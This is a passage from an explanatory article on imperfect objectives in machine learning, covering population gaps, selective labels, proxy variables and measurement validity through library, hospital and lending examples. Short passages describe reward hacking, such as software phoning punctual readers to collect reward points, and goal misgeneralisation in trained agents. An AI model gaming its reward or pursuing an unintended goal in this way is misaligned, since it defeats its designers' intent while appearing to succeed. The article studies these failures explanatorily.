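# Imperfect goal specification in machine learning: wrong populations, poor measures and incomplete loss functions

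## What does a designer tell a learning system, and what stays unsaid?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A designer gathers examples, writes down a numerical test of success, and runs a search for the program that does best on the test. Medical risk scores, product recommendations and chatbots are all made in roughly this way. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the word "specification" for the task of telling such a system exactly what its designers want it to do. They write that the usual design of learning algorithms forces people to write down a simplified stand-in for what they want. A system can then do very well on the stand-in without doing what its designers want.

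Suppose a city library has staff time for 200 reminder calls a week and wants to call readers who are about to keep a book past its due date. The central branch has a file of past loans. Each entry records some facts about the reader and the loan (books out at the time, earlier fines, distance from home, title borrowed) and whether the loan ended in a fine.

### Training as a search for a low average loss

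Write x for the facts about a loan and y for the recorded outcome: 1 for a fine, 0 for none. A model f turns x into a number f(x) between 0 and 1, and the library phones the 200 readers with the highest numbers. A loss function scores each output against the recorded target. One common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². An output of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the reader did get a fine and 0.81 if not. Training looks for the f that makes the average over all n records small:

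(1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

*Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), calls this average the empirical risk. The optimiser is the process that searches for the best-scoring model. A neural network is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its usual optimiser is gradient descent. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Only the loss on the records guides those steps.

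For squared error, we can work out exactly which function the search is heading towards. Suppose four loans have identical x, and one of them ended in a fine. The model has to give all four the same output p, so their average loss is (3p² + (1 − p)²)/4, which is smallest at p = 0.25, the share that ended in a fine. Duarte and colleagues show more generally that the function that minimises expected squared error outputs the average of y among cases with the same x. A perfectly trained library model therefore outputs the frequency of fines among loans like the recorded ones. Most of what can go wrong comes from using fines as the measure and recorded loans as the population.

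Even the loss formula is often a compromise. The natural way to score yes-or-no predictions is to count mistakes, but Duarte and colleagues point out that this count is not differentiable. It changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and designers train on a smooth substitute.

Some systems act instead of predicting. Suppose the library lets software choose and place the calls every morning. Training such a system maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss. In the setup described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the designer writes a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. Training then searches for a policy, a rule for picking actions, with the highest expected total R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … over time. Monday's calls change which books are still out on Tuesday, so the system's choices affect which cases it is scored on.

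The designer still has to supply R, and plausible choices can produce bad results. If R gives one point for every book returned within a day of a call, the software can score highly by phoning punctual readers the evening before they would have returned their books anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding unintended shortcuts like this, which score well without fulfilling the intended goal.

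The data, the recorded target and the loss or reward make up the objective, which is everything that defines success in training. (Many writers, including Rudner and Toner, use "objective function" for the formula alone.) A proxy is a measurable quantity that a designer uses in place of what they want. Proxies occur at every level of the objective. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the empirical risk itself as a proxy, because it is an average over a finite sample, while the quantity of interest is the expected loss over a whole population.

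### The same formula as the designer would have it

Written in the same form, the library's goal is a low average loss over every reader it serves, with each output scored against z (whether the reader really would keep the book too long). The library also wants to meet this goal within certain limits on how it treats people. This differs from the training formula in three places.

| | What the library wants | What the objective contains | Gap |
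|---|---|---|---|
| Whose cases count | every reader the library serves | past loans at the central branch | population |
| What the outcome is | the reader keeps the book past its due date | the loan ended in a fine | variable |
| What makes a result good | few missed late returns, with readers' privacy and goodwill intact | a low average squared error | omitted consideration |

The target population is the set of people or cases on which the system is meant to work. The library's target population includes users of three suburban branches and a van that visits villages, but the file has no loans from any of them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that models for institutional decisions are usually developed for a different population, task or environment from the one in which the institution uses them.

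A designer can also create a population gap on purpose. Duarte and colleagues note that designers commonly train two-way classifiers on equal numbers of each class. Suppose the library does this and its model gives a certain kind of loan a 0.75 probability of ending in a fine. If only 5% of all loans end in a fine, the corrected probability, by Bayes' theorem, is roughly 0.14. The correction is simple arithmetic here because the library knows the rate of fines both in the training data and among all loans, but it knows neither rate for the village van.

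Lateness is the construct, which the designer cares about but cannot observe directly when choosing whom to call. The fine is its operationalisation, the recordable variable that represents it. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well the variable represents the construct. Suppose the desk staff waive fines for regulars they like. Of the four loans above, one ended in a fine, but two of the other three also came back late. The true rate of lateness is 0.75, but the best possible output is still 0.25. Ten thousand more loans from the same desk would make the estimate of 0.25 more precise without bringing it closer to 0.75.

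*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) formalizes the contrast by treating data collection as a chain of functions. A sampling function s picks the cases that enter the data set, and a measurement function t turns each case's true label into the recorded one. Collecting more data changes s but not t. In the paper's hypothetical example, an engineer fixes a smile detector by adding photographs of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that predicts job candidates' suitability, but it doesn't help because the problem lies in the human ratings used as labels.

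An omitted consideration is something the designer cares about that does not appear in the loss or reward. Librarians tend to treat what people read as confidential, so this library would not want its predictions to draw on titles, but the titles are in the file. If borrowers of exam guides return books late slightly more often, a model that uses titles has a slightly lower average loss, and the optimiser will favour it. Murphy gives an extreme example of such an omission, in which a system is rewarded for making paper clips and its designer never specified that it should not kill people.

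Some considerations are also awkward to express in the usual form of reward. Murphy observes that most of the literature defines reward on the current situation and action, or on the latest step, though in general a reward may need to depend on more of the history. For example, the library does not want to phone the same few families every week until they give up borrowing. Scoring each call separately cannot capture this unless the description of the situation includes a log of earlier calls.

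An objective is misspecified when its best solution is not the one the designer would choose. Any of the gaps can cause this, but a gap doesn't always do so. If the staff waived half the fines at random, the model's ideal outputs would all halve, but the ranking, which decides who gets a call, would stay the same. Waivers do damage when they follow a pattern, because they can then change the ranking.

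The gaps also interact. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that a model must be valid, meaning that it predicts what its designers think it predicts, before it can be assessed for values such as fairness. In the library case, for example, a conscientious manager might check that the model makes errors equally often for children and adults. If she checks its predictions against the fines, and the staff never fine children, her result mostly reflects whom the staff choose to fine.

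Suresh and Guttag divide the problem differently. They list six sources of harm, some of which arise after training, when people use the model. One of the six, historical bias, arises even with perfect sampling and measurement, when the designer does not want the model to reproduce the world as it is. In the scheme above, this is an omitted consideration, because the loss does not include the objection to an accurate prediction.

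The formula on the "wanted" side of the comparison is a fiction, because nobody can compute it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that even a single person usually has a coherent set of preferences for such a formula to express. The formula also stands for what the designer wants, which may be bad. A library director who wanted income from fines could specify that goal perfectly. Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent.

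The usual illustration of this problem is the wish-granting genie. Rudner and Toner, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explain that the wisher in such stories gets exactly what he asked for, which may not be what he wanted.

### Failures that a correct objective does not prevent

Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). The population, variable and omission gaps are all differences between the ideal and design specifications. The revealed specification can also differ from the design specification, and that problem calls for different repairs.

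The most familiar problem is poor fit, where the model does badly on the objective itself. Maier and colleagues describe the standard way to break down the gap between a model and the best conceivable one, as the sum of approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. Approximation error arises when, for example, a formula that only adds up its inputs cannot represent distance mattering in winter but hardly at all in summer. Estimation error comes from having too few records, such as forty loans when learning the pattern takes four thousand, and optimisation error comes from stopping the search early. Richer models, more records and longer searches reduce these errors, but Maier and colleagues stress that misspecification would remain even if all three were zero.

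Their boundary differs slightly from the one drawn here because they count biased data sets under estimation error, and so treat part of the population gap as poor fit. A designer can tell a shortage of data from a wrong population by asking whether more records from the same source would help. More records would fix a shortage, but they still wouldn't cover the missing suburbs.

Designers check fit by setting some records aside before training and measuring the loss on them afterwards. If the model has matched accidents of the training records (overfitting), its loss is clearly higher on the held-out records. This test works well for poor fit but cannot detect a misspecified objective, because the held-out loans come from the same branch, are affected by waived fines in the same way, and are scored with the same loss function.

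Models that score equally well on held-out records can also perform differently when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. In the library's file, the readers who get fines might both live far away and borrow many books at once. A model that relies on distance would then score about the same as one that relies on the number of books. If the city opened a tram line to the outer districts, distance would stop mattering and the first model would become less accurate.

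D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied only arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters, among other things. The resulting models performed equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which are evaluations that probe particular behaviours. They found evidence of underspecification in every application. The divergence identifies underspecification because, if the data simply misrepresented the conditions of use, the models ought to share the same defect.

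Goal misgeneralisation is a narrower failure, in which a model in a new setting keeps the capabilities it would need for the intended goal but behaves consistently with some other goal (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). The researchers define "goal" by behaviour alone, without assuming anything about inner desires. In their main example, a simulated agent is rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training another player always demonstrates that order. The researchers then substitute a player that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent follows it skilfully and accumulates negative reward, even though it can observe its past rewards. When they instead flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

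Suppose the library's morning list always showed the most overdue books at the top during training, and the calling software learned to phone whoever was at the top. If someone then re-sorts the list by surname, the software will still place its calls without error, but to the people whose surnames come first alphabetically, however late their books are.

A rough way to tell this apart from a misspecified objective is to score the bad behaviour with the designer's own reward. The reward is at fault for the calls to punctual readers on the eve of their visit, because they score high, but the calls to the Abbotts score low, so there the reward was right and the problem is in what training produced.

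The distinction blurs if the training data count as part of the objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) emphasises that the reward was correct, but the training levels were arguably a poor sample of the later ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes more clearly between an incorrect specification and an underspecified one, which fits several goals that agree on the training data but differ on new data. Under an incorrect objective, the designer's preferred model scores worse than some other model. In the coin game, it scores the same as another model, and something other than the objective determines which one training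 produces.

In practice, a system can have both problems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from others the system might learn, and assumes that the reward is reliable in those situations. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may fail, because designers are also likely to specify the reward wrongly in unusual cases.

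## What goes wrong when the data come from the wrong population?

A model's average error depends on which cases go into the average. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of people in group A and 25% of people in group B. Its designer tests it on a sample that is 90% group A and finds an average error of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. The model then goes into use in a population split evenly between the groups, where the average error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. The error is higher because the mix of people has changed, even though the model is as accurate for each group as it was in the test.

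Statisticians call the mismatch covariate shift when the mix of inputs x differs between the data and the target population, but people with the same x have the same chances of each outcome in both. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) gives the example of diagnostic aids built from data on mostly white patients and then used in hospitals for more diverse patients.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

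If covariate shift is the only problem, the designer can correct for it with weights. A record's weight is its group's share of the target population divided by its group's share of the sample, so group A gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and group B gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average error on the sample is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 25% = 15%, which is the correct error rate for the target population. The designer can calculate this without labelled cases from the target population, as long as its mix of groups is known. When x contains many features, the weight becomes a ratio of densities, p_T(x)/p_S(x), where T stands for target and S for source. Analysts can estimate this ratio by training a second model to tell the two populations' records apart.

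Designers can also use the weights in training, where their effect depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose 10% of group A's library loans come back late and 50% of group B's. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has to give everyone the same number, and the number that minimizes squared error is 0.14 on the original sample and 0.30 on the weighted one. A flexible model that is given group membership outputs 0.1 for group A and 0.5 for group B with or without the weights. The best output for cases with the same x is their average outcome, and weighting doesn't change that average because those cases all have the same weight. So weighting changes how a limited model trades off errors on different kinds of case.

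Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. In a sample of 1,000, half of the weighted estimate comes from the 100 people in group B. The effective sample size is 360 under the usual formula in survey statistics, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

Weighting cannot fix every gap in the data. If the sample had no one from group B, there would be no records to weight, as with the library whose file has no loans from the village van. Weighting also fails if the same x predicts different outcomes in the two places. Living ten miles from the library might predict lateness in town but not in a village where the van stops every Tuesday. Nor can weighting correct for recording the wrong variable, such as fines that staff waive for regulars.

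### Labels that exist only because someone ordered a test

In many data sets, an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome, a problem called selective labels. A hospital finds out whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test, and a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, credit a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning. Researchers in diagnostic medicine had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias.

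Selective labels are harder to deal with than a shift in the mix of cases, because whoever makes the decision often knows things that aren't in the data. If two patients have identical heart tracings, the doctor may send only the one with worse chest pain for the test.

Schubert and colleagues study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors first look for it with an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. To confirm it, they use catheterization, an invasive procedure that shows the coronary arteries, but only on patients they already suspect have the syndrome. The syndrome has several forms. STEMI, a kind of heart attack, is defined by its pattern on the ECG. Unstable angina, in which the muscle is short of blood but blood tests show no sign of dead tissue, can occur with a normal ECG.

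A model that sees only the ECG should simply be unable to predict the forms that leave no trace on it. The researchers show that selective testing can turn this inability into a wrong prediction. In their simulation, x runs from 0 (a normal-looking ECG) to 1 (a very abnormal one). In the version with the most invisible disease that they examined in detail, about 32% of patients have an invisible form of the disease, whatever their x. Among the rest, the chance of a visible form rises with x from 5% to 35%. There is also a clinical sign that the model never sees, which 90% of patients with the invisible form have and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of the patients who have the sign. They test the others at a rate that climbs from 5% to 90% as x increases. Bayes' rule then gives these figures for the two ends of the scale:

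| ECG | Share tested | Disease among tested | Disease among untested | Disease among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking (x = 0) | 35% | 75% | 14% | 35% |
| Very abnormal (x = 1) | 90% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A patient with a normal-looking ECG is usually tested only because something else worried the doctor, and the doctor was usually right to worry. So among tested patients, those with normal ECGs have disease more often than those with abnormal ones. A model that fits the tested patients perfectly will therefore rank normal ECGs as riskier, which is backwards for untested patients and for patients as a whole.

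The researchers measured ranking with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5. When testing was random, the simulated model ranked untested patients better than chance. As testing became more targeted, its AUC fell below 0.5, reaching 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. When they instead varied the amount of invisible disease, the ranking reversed once invisible disease made up roughly 35–40% of all cases. The reversal occurred only when testing was selective and the ECG could not show part of the target. A model trained only on the visible form stayed above chance throughout.

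They then looked for the same pattern in real patients. Their first data set, from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital in the US, included 2,437 visits that led to catheterization within ten days and 65,854 visits with neither catheterization nor a stress test. They took three foundation models for ECGs (networks already trained on large collections of recordings) and trained them further on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among catheterized patients, the three models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked whether they had a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days, and 12.7% did. The models had AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478 for these events and 0.387 to 0.442 for deaths alone.

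The second data set consisted of 19,955 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, China. All of these patients had undergone imaging of their coronary arteries, and their records included the form of the disease. The researchers trained a separate model for each form, froze the models, and applied them to the American patients.

| Model trained to predict | AUC for adverse events, untested US patients |
|---|---|
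| Blocked-artery heart attack (OMI) | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without the STEMI pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

The rate of adverse events among untested patients rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 30.5% in the highest under the blocked-artery model, but fell from 34.3% to 5.7% under the unstable-angina model. Under the model for the whole syndrome, the rate was high in both the lowest- and highest-scoring groups, and the model was almost useless overall. This is consistent with its training data, in which unstable angina accounted for 70% of the positive cases.

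The clinical results are harder to interpret than the simulation. In the first experiment, both the patients and the outcome changed. The outcome went from a procedure that doctors choose to perform to an event that patients suffer, and this may account for some of the fall in AUC. The unstable-angina model's reversed ranking also has a simpler possible explanation. The Chongqing labels count patients with STEMI or NSTEMI as negatives for unstable angina, so a model trained on them should learn to give low scores to ECGs that resemble those of heart attacks. The model's AUC for adverse events was already below chance, at 0.402, among the catheterized American patients. The simulation proves that selection alone can reverse a ranking. The hospital data are consistent with that, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the reversal was due to selection.

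The researchers tried to fix the problem in the simulation by reweighting the data. Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUC unchanged at 0.378. They make normal-looking ECGs count for more, but the normal-looking ECGs in the data still come from patients whom doctors worried about. Weights based on the true chance of being tested, which also depends on the sign that the model never sees, raised the AUC to 0.638. A hospital could calculate such weights only if it recorded everything that led its doctors to order a test.

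Training on the visible form alone also gave 0.638 and did not require knowing how doctors choose whom to test. But it required labels that separate the visible form from the invisible one, and its probabilities for the disease as a whole were less accurate because it left out the invisible cases. Schubert and colleagues recommend choosing targets that the inputs can reveal, or adding inputs such as symptoms and blood tests. An ECG model that follows the first suggestion is not trained to find unstable angina, so the hospital would need another way to detect it.

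### Estimating the error before anyone uses the model

A hospital that is thinking of adopting a model from elsewhere can face both problems together. Its patients differ from those in the original data, and the original data have outcomes only for patients whom somebody tested. Ulichney and Coston derive an estimate of the model's average loss in the new hospital from labelled records at the old one and unlabelled records at the new one. In its simplest form, it averages the following over all patients at the old hospital:

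[p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × [D/π(x)] × loss

D is 1 if the patient has a label and 0 if not, and π(x) is the chance that a patient with features x gets one. Suppose that in the example with groups A and B, doctors at the old hospital tested 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A tested patient from group B now has a weight of 5 × 1/0.2 = 25, and one from group A has a weight of about 0.69. A sample of 1,000 patients includes only 20 tested patients from group B, and they account for half of the total weight in the estimate.

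An estimate that relies so heavily on so few people is fragile. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the weights with a second model that predicts the loss from x, averaging its predictions over the new hospital's patients. They combine the two using a technique called double machine learning, so that the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the model. If each is off by a tenth, the bias is on the order of a hundredth.

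The method rests on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, who gets a label is as good as random.
- Patients with the same features have the same chances of each outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the old hospital has some chance of getting a label.
- The new hospital has no kind of patient that is absent, or vanishingly rare, at the old one.

The data can partly test the third assumption, but they cannot directly test the first two.

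Ulichney and Coston tried the method on records from US intensive care units, with one hospital as the source and three with different patients as targets. They first simulated the outcomes and the testing decisions, so that they knew the true error. Their estimate had the least bias at all three target hospitals, but at each one, at least one method that corrects for a single problem had an overall error that was not clearly higher. They then used real laboratory results, which exist only where a doctor ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart strain, the uncorrected estimate of the error was well below theirs at two of the hospitals. The true error is unknown here, so this result shows that the correction can change the estimate substantially, but not that the corrected estimate is right.

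The first assumption fails in the ECG study, where doctors act on symptoms that the model's data omit. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affects both testing and outcomes, every method they compared, including their own, became more biased as the factor grew stronger. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper on whether algorithms can improve on human decisions, reports that the analyst can obtain a single answer if labels are missing at random given the recorded data and every kind of case has some chance of a label. The analyst can obtain only a range of answers if a judge or doctor saw more than the data contain.

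The range can be wide. Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients and find that 90 are ill. The rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 700 are ill, to 79%, if all of them are. Narrowing the range requires more information or assumptions.

Expert opinion can provide further information. In neurological prognosis, treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes scoring a model in the usual way on cases whose outcome is certain, and scoring it on the others against experts' guesses about what would have happened. This brings the missing patients into the evaluation, but it creates a measurement problem by replacing an outcome with a human judgement.

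### A bound from partial knowledge of who is missing

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, study a related problem, in which selection determines who is in the data set at all. For example, a developer might have complete records from one hospital but only census-style statistics for the country. The method assumes the developer knows the full distribution of some of the variables that affect selection, such as income, and only the mean and variance of the rest. It gives an upper bound on the model's average loss in the wider population.

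The ceiling comes from multiplying each record's loss by two factors, an ordinary weight for the known variables and a second factor that allows for the worst case on the others. Suppose disability also affects who goes to this hospital, and the developer doesn't know how many low-income people in the country are disabled. Among the hospital's low-income patients, 10% are smokers with heart disease. The figure is 20% for those with a disability and 5% for those without. Whatever the national mix of disabled and non-disabled people, the share of smokers with heart disease among people on low incomes cannot exceed 20%, so the method gives such a record a second factor of 20/10 = 2. It assumes the worst case in this way for every combination of features and outcome, so the result is a ceiling rather than an estimate.

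This argument assumes that the 20% and 5% figures are the same outside the hospital as inside it. More generally, once the analyst accounts for all the variables that drive selection, being in the data must carry no further information about a person's features or outcome. Every kind of person in the population must also have some chance of being in the data. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which other variables drive selection, because the method finds candidates by comparing the hospital's averages with the national ones, but it can only find variables that the hospital recorded.

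Liu and colleagues tested the ceiling by simulating biased selection from All of Us, a US research programme with health data on several hundred thousand people. The ceiling was at or above the true loss in 97% of their tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative, ordinary weighting on the known variables. A method designed to err on the high side should do better on this measure, so the size of the overestimate also matters. In 95% of the tests, the ceiling was no more than 0.17 too high in log loss, a standard score for predicted probabilities. They also treated a real hospital database from Boston as the biased sample and All of Us as the population, and the ceiling came close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and diabetes. However, people volunteer for All of Us, so it is also a selected group.

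Small samples and strong selection can make the ceiling too low, and the researchers provide diagnostics for this problem. They also focus on data with a few categorical variables, where counting is enough to estimate the frequencies. A raw ECG, with thousands of measurements, is very different from such data.

### When the model chooses its own future data

So far, people have decided which cases get labels, but once an organisation acts on a model's scores, those scores partly determine it too. A library that refuses loans to readers with high risk scores will never learn whether those readers would have returned the books, so next year's training data will not include them.

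*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how badly this can go. A lender has two kinds of applicant, coded x = −1 (90% of them) and x = 1 (10%), and every one of them would repay. The lender's model computes a score θx, where θ is a single adjustable number between 0 and some maximum B, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability of repayment. The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. With repayment data on everybody, the best value is θ = 0, at which every applicant gets a probability of 0.5 and is accepted. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1, sees that they all repay, and retrains on them. The loss on these data keeps falling as θ increases, so training pushes θ to its maximum. If B is 5, the retrained model gives the other 90% of applicants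 a 0.7% chance of repaying.

The lender could not detect the problem from the new data, because the model's predictions for the people it accepts are almost perfect. The example depends on a very restricted model, which cannot give both kinds of applicant a high score. It proves that retraining on accepted cases can produce the worst result the model allows, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that applicants do not change in response to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues mainly study settings where they do, known as performative prediction.

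Their repair is to keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume a pessimistic loss for them. The lender uses accepted applicants with similar features to work out a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. If the chance can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and an accepted applicant 0.4 units away has a chance of 0.7, the rejected applicant's chance is between 0.5 and 0.9. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants a round and 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than any of its competitors to the model a lender would reach with complete repayment data. One competitor, a relative of Ulichney and Coston's estimator, diverged. The researchers suggest that it diverged because a strict cut-off leaves some applicants with no chance of getting a label, which breaks one of the assumptions such estimators need.

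The lender still has to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar people, and it cannot learn this from the accepted cases alone. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the lender can estimate it by accepting a small number of applicants at random. Those loans may lose money, but they produce labels that no earlier decision has filtered.

### Good predictions of people, bad estimates of a population

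Sometimes the designer only needs to predict a total or a proportion. A pollster wants to know what share of voters support a measure, and the library's director may only want to know how many books will come back late next month. Even a sample with the perfect mix can then lead the designer to choose the wrong model, because the loss function scores predictions about individuals.

*Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2023) illustrates this with two people who each have a true value of 0. One model predicts 0 and 1 for them, and another predicts −2 and 2.

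| Predictions | Average squared error per person | Predicted mean | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −2 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second model is eight times worse at predicting individuals, yet its estimate of the mean is exactly right. Its errors have opposite signs and cancel in the mean, but the individual score doesn't reflect this because it squares each error before adding them up.

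The problem was noticed in a survey method called multilevel regression and poststratification. The analyst fits a model to a survey, uses it to predict the answer for each combination of characteristics (women of 18–25 with a degree, for instance), and averages the predictions using census counts. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people to test whether scores for predicting individual answers pick good models for this purpose. Two of the variables predicted the outcome equally strongly, but only one of them also strongly influenced who answered the survey. Leaving that one out biases the population estimate, while leaving out the other mainly makes it less precise. The scores identified the best and worst models for estimating the population average, but did not rank the models in between correctly.

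Kuh and colleagues had expected the unrepresentative sample to be the main difficulty, so they also tried a score that weights respondents to match the population. That score ranked the models in the wrong order too. Weighting changes how much each person's error counts, but the score still ignores the signs of the errors when it adds them up, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel.

Kennedy and colleagues solve this by combining the errors before squaring. For each combination of characteristics, they subtract the observed share from the predicted share and multiply the difference by the number of such people in the population. They then add up the results and square the total. In their simulations, this score ranked the models correctly, although it underestimated the size of the error. It would be a poor score for choosing whom to phone, because a model can do well on it while being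 wrong about nearly everyone.

### Is there one distribution to draw from?

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution, and that future cases will be drawn from the same one. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions...* that no such distribution exists for data about people, and that talking as if one did hides a choice somebody made about the population.

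Suppose a lender searches millions of people for those with a certain very favourable profile and finds three, two of whom defaulted. Calling 2/3 the true probability of default for that profile would be odd, since one more year of data might change it to 2/5. The figure depends on which years and places the lender includes, and nothing about the profile determines which ones to include.

Their experiment shows that this also matters in less extreme cases. They trained models to predict income from US census data for the four largest states, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017, and compared the predictions for 2018. For well-tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by 10% or more depending on the training years, though accuracy was nearly the same. A designer who compared the models on accuracy alone would therefore see no reason to care which years were used, even though the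 choice might matter to someone whose loan application depends on the score.

Höltgen and Williamson also answer the objection that learning theory needs the distribution. They consider an urn that contains every case in a finite population, from which the training set is drawn. They prove that, for a large enough training set and a suitably limited class of models, the error on the training cases is close to the error on the remaining cases for the vast majority of possible draws. The proof only requires counting draws, and it follows the classical proof with small changes.

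That result weakens the practical case against the usual framework as much as it supports the alternative. If the mathematics hardly changes, a careful analyst can work in either. Ulichney and Coston write everything in terms of distributions, and they still have to name a source and a target and state how the two differ. The urn also does not protect against selective labels, because the theorem covers most possible draws and the patients a doctor picks for catheterization are not a typical draw. Höltgen and Williamson accept that a fixed distribution is a useful idealisation in stable settings such as gambling devices, and they think the choice of framework matters more for evaluating models than for training them.

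Their advice to name the population holds up whether or not true distributions exist. If a hospital reports that its model had an error of 7% on patients whom its doctors chose to test between 2015 and 2024, another hospital can see what it would have to check before relying on the figure. It couldn't see this from the error rate alone.

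## What goes wrong when a recorded variable stands in for the thing wanted?

Suppose a hospital has complete records for exactly the patients it serves. It wants to offer extra help to those who need the most care, but nobody records how much care each patient needs. The billing department records what each patient costs, so the hospital trains a model to predict spending and offers help to the patients with the highest predictions.

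Spending depends on need, but also on how much of the needed care a patient manages to get. As a simple formula, spending equals need times access, where access is a fraction between 0 and 1:

| | Need | Access | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Patient B | 7 | 1 | 7 |

A model that predicts spending perfectly ranks Patient B first, although Patient A needs more care. More records or a better model of spending would not change the order, because the predictions already have no error.

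If the hospital offers help to everyone with predicted spending of at least 7, a patient with full access qualifies with a need of 7, but a patient with an access of 0.6 must have a need of 7/0.6, or about 11.7. Among patients with the same predicted spending, those with less access are therefore sicker. If access were reduced equally for everyone, the ranking would not change. When access varies systematically between groups, the gap between the proxy (spending) and the construct (need) also differs between groups, which is called label bias.

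### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply social scientists' methods to machine learning. They argue that many of the harms described in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct (the thing to be measured) and its operationalisation (how it is measured), and that computer scientists tend to treat the two as the same thing.

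Height is a simple example. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, each reading is the true height plus an error, and the average approaches the true height if the errors average to zero. On dating websites, however, men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles would still leave both averages too high, especially the men's.

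Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results at different times when the construct hasn't changed. Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in students' test scores as a proxy for how effective a teacher is. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. In the UK, the Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. If two monthly salaries of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and 29 April, both could fall in the same window, and the system would record a monthly income of £2,000 and cut the claimant's benefit. Shifting the start of the window and checking whether the result changed would have exposed the fault.

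Hospital bills would probably pass a reliability check, but that doesn't make spending a good measure of need. That is a matter of validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven kinds:

| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | whether the measurements look plausible | a teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | whether the variable covers the construct and nothing else | spending reflects access to care as well as health |
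| Convergent | whether it agrees with established measures of the same construct | a teacher with excellent reviews received a low value-added score |
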